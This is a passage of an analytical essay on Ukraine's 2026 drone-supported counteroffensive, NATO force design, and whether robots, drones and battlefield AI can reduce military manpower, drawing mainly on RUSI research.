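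*Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports that these vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground. They rode in armoured trucks, according to *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026). The attack is therefore better evidence for carriers than for tanks.

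Progress could be far slower than Watling's five to ten days for a sector. *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (Terajima, 2026) describes soldiers crossing a minefield and wading a river to reach Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometres that took more than a month to capture. It puts the operation's total gains by 14 October at 16 villages and 277 square kilometres, or about two square kilometres a day over five months. Russia averaged 13 a day along the entire front in 2025. The true total may be lower, since *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) puts the gain at about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres). Axe also credits part of the success to crewed aircraft, which hardly feature in Watling's seven phases.

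Rose thinks Vivaldi shows how Ukraine might achieve a breakthrough on a larger scale, but that remains a hope. Ukraine has shown that it can move armour again where it first wins control of the air close to the ground. To win that control, it had to concentrate drones in one sector, much as armies used to concentrate tanks.

It's also unclear how much of the deadlock is due to drones. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, points out that Ukraine lacks trained staff officers to plan large operations. It also notes that Ukraine seized around 1,000 square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, but had lost the ground by March 2025. In the New York Times' *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* (2026), Watling said that Russian forces struggle to combine different arms because soldiers lack the training to understand their orders. A better-trained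 army might manage larger attacks under the same drones, but none has tried.

### What should NATO copy?

Watling doubts that NATO should simply adopt Ukraine's present methods. The Ukrainian army of 2025 was relying on its third or fourth echelon, the troops who replace earlier ones that have been worn down, and most of them were defending an area and trying to inflict losses. NATO is preparing its first echelon, its most ready forces, for a possible war in 2028. They would start with better training and equipment than those Ukrainian troops, and they would have to attack to retake ground from Russia.

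The contrast is sound for the opening of a war, but the first echelon doesn't last. After a year or two of fighting, NATO would also be using hastily trained replacements and whatever weapons its factories could make quickly, and it would need much of what Ukraine has learned about fighting with cheap drones.

Justin Bronk, who studies air power at RUSI, makes a stronger case against copying Ukraine in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*. Defense News (2025) discussed his argument that summer in an article on whether NATO should build $500 drones instead of $5 million tanks. Bronk says Russia has the most formidable counter-drone defences in the world, with jammers, netting and short-range air defences throughout its ground forces. Ukraine's dependence on drones lets Russia concentrate on improving these defences. A NATO army that relied on drones would attack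 Russia where it is best prepared and let it neglect the threats NATO is better at posing.

Bronk accepts that drones cause most Russian losses, but argues that they are so effective partly because minefields hold the Russians up and artillery, missiles and glide bombs force them to spread out. Without those weapons, Russia could counter the drones more easily. He would rather spend the money on suppressing Russian air defences so that aircraft can drop guided bombs, which cost $20,000–30,000 each and can destroy an armoured vehicle. Destroying a tank with five drones costs about the same at Schmidt's price. But Bronk's figure leaves out the cost of the aircraft and of the long campaign needed before it could fly safely over the front.

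Events have weakened part of Bronk's argument. He wrote that Ukraine was slowly losing ground despite its skill with drones, but in 2026 it began to win some back, using drones for much of the preparation. Russia's defences did not stop the drones near Lyman. But Ukraine won there by combining drones with infantry, armoured vehicles and aircraft, which is close to what Bronk recommends. His warning that Western armies would buy drones more slowly than Ukraine, and with less experience of using them, still applies. Bronk and Watling are colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked at rival institutions.

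Watling wants NATO to borrow Ukraine's way of dividing the battlefield. A brigade would fight in the contested zone, the division above it would fight the middle battle, and the corps would strike the deep area. He also wants supporting fires to make up more of the force. A company of perhaps a hundred soldiers attacking by his method is likely to need a battalion of supporting troops and weapons, while the other companies wait to take the next objectives. The commander on the spot would have to coordinate drones, jamming, artillery and air defence, which used to be the job of a brigade headquarters.

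Making vehicles easier to repair probably means giving up rubber tracks and fitting sensors and armour in modules that a workshop can replace separately. In Watling's newest paper for RUSI, he and Tollast add that drone teams need to train routinely with other arms at close quarters, and that regulations should allow it.

These changes would make a battlegroup, which is a battalion with troops from other arms attached, about as large as a regiment. Milley and Schmidt drew the opposite conclusion about size from the same war and wanted small, highly mobile units. Unless an army recruits more soldiers, it would also have fewer battlegroups, each with more of the front to cover, and Watling doesn't work out the consequences.

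## Can AI and robots take the place of soldiers?

Watling's method of attack uses a battalion to support each assaulting company, but Western armies already struggle to find recruits. Some of their leaders say that robots will make up for the shortage. In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, Watling (2024) replied that no evidence supports this for land forces. He argues that automation moves people to other jobs within an army without reducing the total, and that it may increase both the number of people and the range of skills an army needs.

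### A squad with a robot

Watling imagines an infantry squad of 12 soldiers in three fire teams, equipped with a surveillance drone and a small tracked robot carrying a machine gun. The two teams that have to assault the enemy position keep all their soldiers, because a tracked robot can't storm a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners.

The third team provides covering fire, which the robot does well. Watling says that in tests such machines have suppressed the enemy far more accurately than a human machine-gunner. He has also watched them keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate, so a soldier has to supervise the robot. That soldier needs a companion in case one of them is wounded. The drone's pilot is looking into goggles or at a screen, so he shouldn't go with the assault teams and can't safely sit alone near the enemy.

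If the three teams are the same size, the assault teams have eight soldiers in total. Adding the pilot, a companion for the pilot and two people to mind the robot brings the squad back to 12. The pilot could perhaps sit with the two people minding the robot, and the squad would then need one fewer soldier.

Watling accepts that the new squad might be much more lethal. That weakens his conclusion, because an army that gets more firepower from each squad may need fewer squads. But more firepower doesn't help much with searching a building or guarding prisoners, and Watling thinks such tasks require "irreducible minimums" of people.

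Enemy drones also take up soldiers' time. In his 2025 fieldwork, Watling found that the best Ukrainian infantry sections had seven soldiers: a commander and two teams of three. When the section is moving, one soldier in each team watches for drones instead of Russian infantry. When it holds a position, one whole team does.

### The people behind each machine

In June 2022, Watling went with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that wanted to fly an autonomous drone with a camera over Russian positions. Eight people drove into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and stayed for several hours. The mission needed an operator, a technician and a communications specialist, and the rest of the party kept them alive. Others outside the group surveyed the radio signals along the drone's route and studied the pictures it took.

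His largest figure is for the Reaper, an American drone with a crew of two. A long mission takes three or four crews in turn, or six to eight people, which at first looked like a saving over crewed aircraft. Then commanders realised that the Reaper could also photograph a much wider area and collect radio signals, and they needed analysts to interpret the images and signals. By the 2010s, keeping up a single Reaper patrol could involve as many as 150 people. Michael McCurry, a US Army major general, made the same observation in The Droning Company's *Army* (2023), calling it a paradox that "our 'unmanned' formations are larger than our manned formations".

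The Reaper is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of those 150 people were there because commanders wanted more intelligence, and an army content with the old amount could have used fewer people. Watling also says that automated analysis has since reduced the number, though it remains well above what aerial reconnaissance used to require. Software is getting better at studying images, so the number may keep falling.

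Maintenance is harder to automate. An infantry battalion can keep its machine guns working with one armourer and some tools. A platoon of armed robots has engines, tracks, sensors, radios and software to maintain, and the mechanic who repairs a track may not be able to debug the code. A damaged robot is too heavy to lift, so the battalion also needs a recovery vehicle with its own crew. Watling saw autonomous vehicles drive themselves into soft ground and get stuck during trials on Salisbury Plain and in the United States. He says in *Mass Precision Strike* that a drone force also has to update its software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks, or enemy countermeasures will make it steadily less effective.

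Watling and Robert Tollast reached the same conclusion about manpower in their November 2026 paper on the infantry battalion. According to RUSI, they found that drones help a battalion see, strike, survive and move, but hold "no such promise" of reducing the need for personnel, because the drones need operators, maintainers, supplies and protection. They recommend pairing drones with mortars and anti-tank guided weapons, and describe infantry as decisive for taking and holding ground. Drone pilots would have to keep their core combat skills. Watling and Tollast do want drones and ground robots to carry supplies over the last and most dangerous stretch, and they expect the battalion to lose many of these machines.

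Tollast told Forces News that each elite drone pilot is supported by people who understand antennas, people who know about concealment and people who dig the position. He said pilots who have killed 300 Russians do exist, but the public pictures them working alone.

The paper examines how a typical British light infantry battalion of 561 people could use drones for reconnaissance, strike, interception and resupply. If the battalion can't grow, it has to take its drone crews from other jobs, and a drone force of 56 would use a tenth of its people. This is a good reason not to expect a drone-equipped battalion to be smaller, but an army could still have fewer battalions if each one can cover more ground.

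### Where machines do save people

Watling accepts that robots would reduce the number of soldiers needed to fire weapons. Two people could oversee the firing of a whole anti-tank platoon's robots, but he expects the soldiers this frees to work instead as sentries, mechanics and recovery crews. Ukrainian units have since begun to use one operator for several drones, so his prediction can now be tested in practice.

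Lasar's Group now assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* explains that this is possible because software flies each drone to and from the target, which may be 35–60 km away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. The pilot is needed only for the few minutes it takes to line up the strike.

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo drones that work in a similar way. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One assault battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't say whether the battalion also used more drones or more people, so the labour saved on each delivery is unknown.

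Sharing a pilot saves few people if nothing else changes. Five missions like the one Watling joined in 2022 would take 40 people, or 36 with one pilot for all five drones. If the drones took off from the same place, they could also share the technician, the communications specialist and the guards, and the total might fall below 20. But the enemy could then destroy all five drones and their crew with one strike.

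Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis drone brigade, told the defence publication Oboronka that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people.

The most serious evidence against Watling comes from the front line. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that Ukraine is "replacing infantry in many cases" with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5–10 km of front, or one for every 400–800 metres. A republished version, *No tenemos infantería*, adds that 12 drone operators with enough drones can do the work of dozens of infantry. It also quotes a commander in the 12th Azov Brigade's sector who described areas with "absolutely no Ukrainian infantry", which soldiers enter only for specific tasks.

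Watling has partly accepted that machines can replace soldiers. He, Tollast and Reynolds write in *Air Manoeuvre Forces in European Large-Scale Combat Operations* that precision strike can let a force deny a place to the enemy without occupying it. Drones can therefore replace some of the soldiers who would otherwise have to defend from trenches.

Ukraine holds its front thinly because it is short of soldiers, not by choice. Livingstone reports that front-line units often have only 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000 people. Russian soldiers slip through the gaps, and Watling urged Ukraine in 2025 to bring in many recruits quickly. Drones have let Ukraine survive this dangerous shortage, but a NATO government that deliberately cut its infantry would be accepting the same gaps.

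Ground robots have also done work that once required a soldier to be present. Ukrainian officers say that a robot with a machine gun held a position alone for 45 days in late 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* notes that it was serviced and reloaded every 48 hours. Near Kupiansk, Ukrainian forces cleared a Russian strongpoint with ground robots and strike drones without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth*. That assault is an exception to Watling's rule that robots can't assault a trench.

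The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. According to the article, Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and urban buildings. Robots also need people to drive and maintain them. Watling found that the drivers can sit far to the brigade's rear, because a two-second video delay hardly matters at 12–15 km/h, though it would probably crash an FPV drone. The maintenance team still has to dig in closer to the front.

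Robots can also save manpower by reducing losses, which Watling's squad example leaves out. Suppose a force with 1,000 posts loses 5% of its soldiers each month. It needs 600 replacements a year to keep those posts filled. If robots took over enough of the dangerous journeys to halve the losses, it would need 300, even with the same number of posts. Ukraine's defence ministry said in April that robots had saved lives "more than 22,000 times" by going into the most dangerous zones instead of soldiers. That must be a count of missions, since most of those soldiers would have come back alive, but saving even a small fraction of 22,000 lives would matter to an army this short of people.

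### Terminal guidance

Software could save more pilots if it could also carry out the attack. Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to its target without the pilot. In one form, "pixel lock", the pilot marks the target on the screen and the software follows it. This should help when jamming or the curve of the ground cuts the video link just before impact.

The Ukrainian pilots Watling asked about pixel lock in August 2025 were unimpressed. An officer in a drone regiment told him that his pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed", because it made them much less effective against most targets. It did help against air defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines, unlike a soldier in a treeline or a vehicle under netting. Watling reports this as the prevailing view among the operators he met, but he gives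 no hit rates.

A year later, Maksym Savanevskyi, whose company The Fourth Law makes targeting software, made a much more favourable claim. He told Oboronka that the software makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. If he means the share of drones that hit, a fourfold gain is possible only where no more than a quarter were hitting before. That fits units under heavy jamming, whereas Watling's officer was talking about pilots who still had a video feed. Both claims could be right, although Savanevskyi is describing his own product.

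Fully autonomous drones cost more. Andrii Chulyk, head of Sine Engineering, another supplier, estimated that a future drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000–3,000. A piloted night-flying FPV drone with targeting software costs about $700, so the autonomous drone would have to replace three or four of them to pay for itself. Sine Engineering says it can replace up to ten on hard missions, but those are the missions that would suit the company's product best.

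Many units have dealt with jamming by keeping human pilots but connecting them to their drones by fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. The cable preserves the video feed, so pilots need pixel lock less, but it doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed.

The 2026 results have not overturned what Watling heard, at least for attacks where the pilot can see. The bomber and cargo systems automate the journey but leave the last few minutes to a person. They are also some way from being a swarm, a word that Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), calls one of the most overused in the war. But Watling's interviews are more than a year old, and better software could fix the weakness he described, poor recognition of irregular shapes, without any change to the drone.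 Armies should therefore retest it regularly.

### Ukraine's "war of operating systems"

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, expects AI to change far more than the last seconds of a drone's flight. "AI will form a new paradigm of warfare," he told Reuters in June, adding that it was already doing so. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reports that Ukraine already uses AI to fly drones at targets, help plan operations and analyse Russian missile attacks. Tsvok wants to join these tools into one operating system that would recommend decisions at every level, from a front-line unit to strategic command.

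Such a system would analyse data from the whole 1,200 km front much faster than staff officers can, which would shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. If the war continues, Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years. The side that has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions would gain the advantage.

Tsvok's forecast is mainly about speed. In his account, the system makes recommendations to human commanders, and he doesn't predict that Ukraine will need fewer soldiers. Hunder notes that most drones still have pilots and that Ukraine's armed forces number around a million. Watling accepted in 2024 that a handful of people can survey a vast array of sensors and assign weapons to targets, as they do in an air defence network, but he objected that "it still takes many more people to keep that network integrated". If Tsvok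 is right, headquarters might shrink while signals and software units grow.

Noah Sylvia, a colleague of Watling's, doubts that AI has mattered as much as Tsvok suggests. He argues that connecting data systems has done more for Ukraine's success than AI or automation. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, in which he makes this argument, was published in November 2026 and draws on his observations and conversations in Ukraine. AI needs large amounts of good data, and Ukraine's armed forces are so decentralised that reliable feeds are often hard to get even for routine purposes.

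He found that AI mostly performs narrow tasks, such as tracking objects in video or helping a drone navigate without satellites. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory shoot down drones on their own, but their crews rarely if ever let them. Technicians and users called the autonomous mode immature and largely ineffective, partly because the training data can't keep up with Russia's changes to its drones. People aim the guns by remote control instead. Software that suggests plans to commanders is promising, but it helps only where the data is available, the staff know the software's limits and the model is good enough.

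Sylvia's main example of successful integration is DELTA, which began as a shared picture of the battlefield and now also handles targeting and planning. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, cites a Ukrainian ministry's statement that DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

Tsvok and Sylvia agree that data has to come first, but disagree about how soon Ukraine can bring together enough of it for AI to be useful beyond narrow tasks. Tsvok runs a centre set up to do this, which may make him optimistic, but he also knows what Ukraine is building. Sylvia describes what units were using in 2026, which doesn't show what they will have by 2030.

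### Britain's bet on uncrewed systems

Britain has to decide what to fund before anyone knows who is right. Its Defence Investment Plan, published in mid-2026, commits £5 billion to military drones, more than £5 billion to military AI and £1.8 billion to a Digital Targeting Web, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The web will link sensors and weapons so that commanders can choose and strike targets faster, much as DELTA does.

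The sums total about £12 billion, or 4% of the £298 billion Britain plans to spend on defence over four years. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, calls them eye-watering, but Britain is still far from following Schmidt's advice to give away the tanks and buy drones.

Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, still thinks the plan leaves Britain exposed. In RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026), he calls the emphasis on uncrewed systems "a bold bet on technological solutions with no margin for error" unless Britain buys and fields them quickly. Watling and Tollast are concerned that even if the new drones arrive on time, the British Army, which is already short of people, will have to find the crews to fly, repair and protect them.
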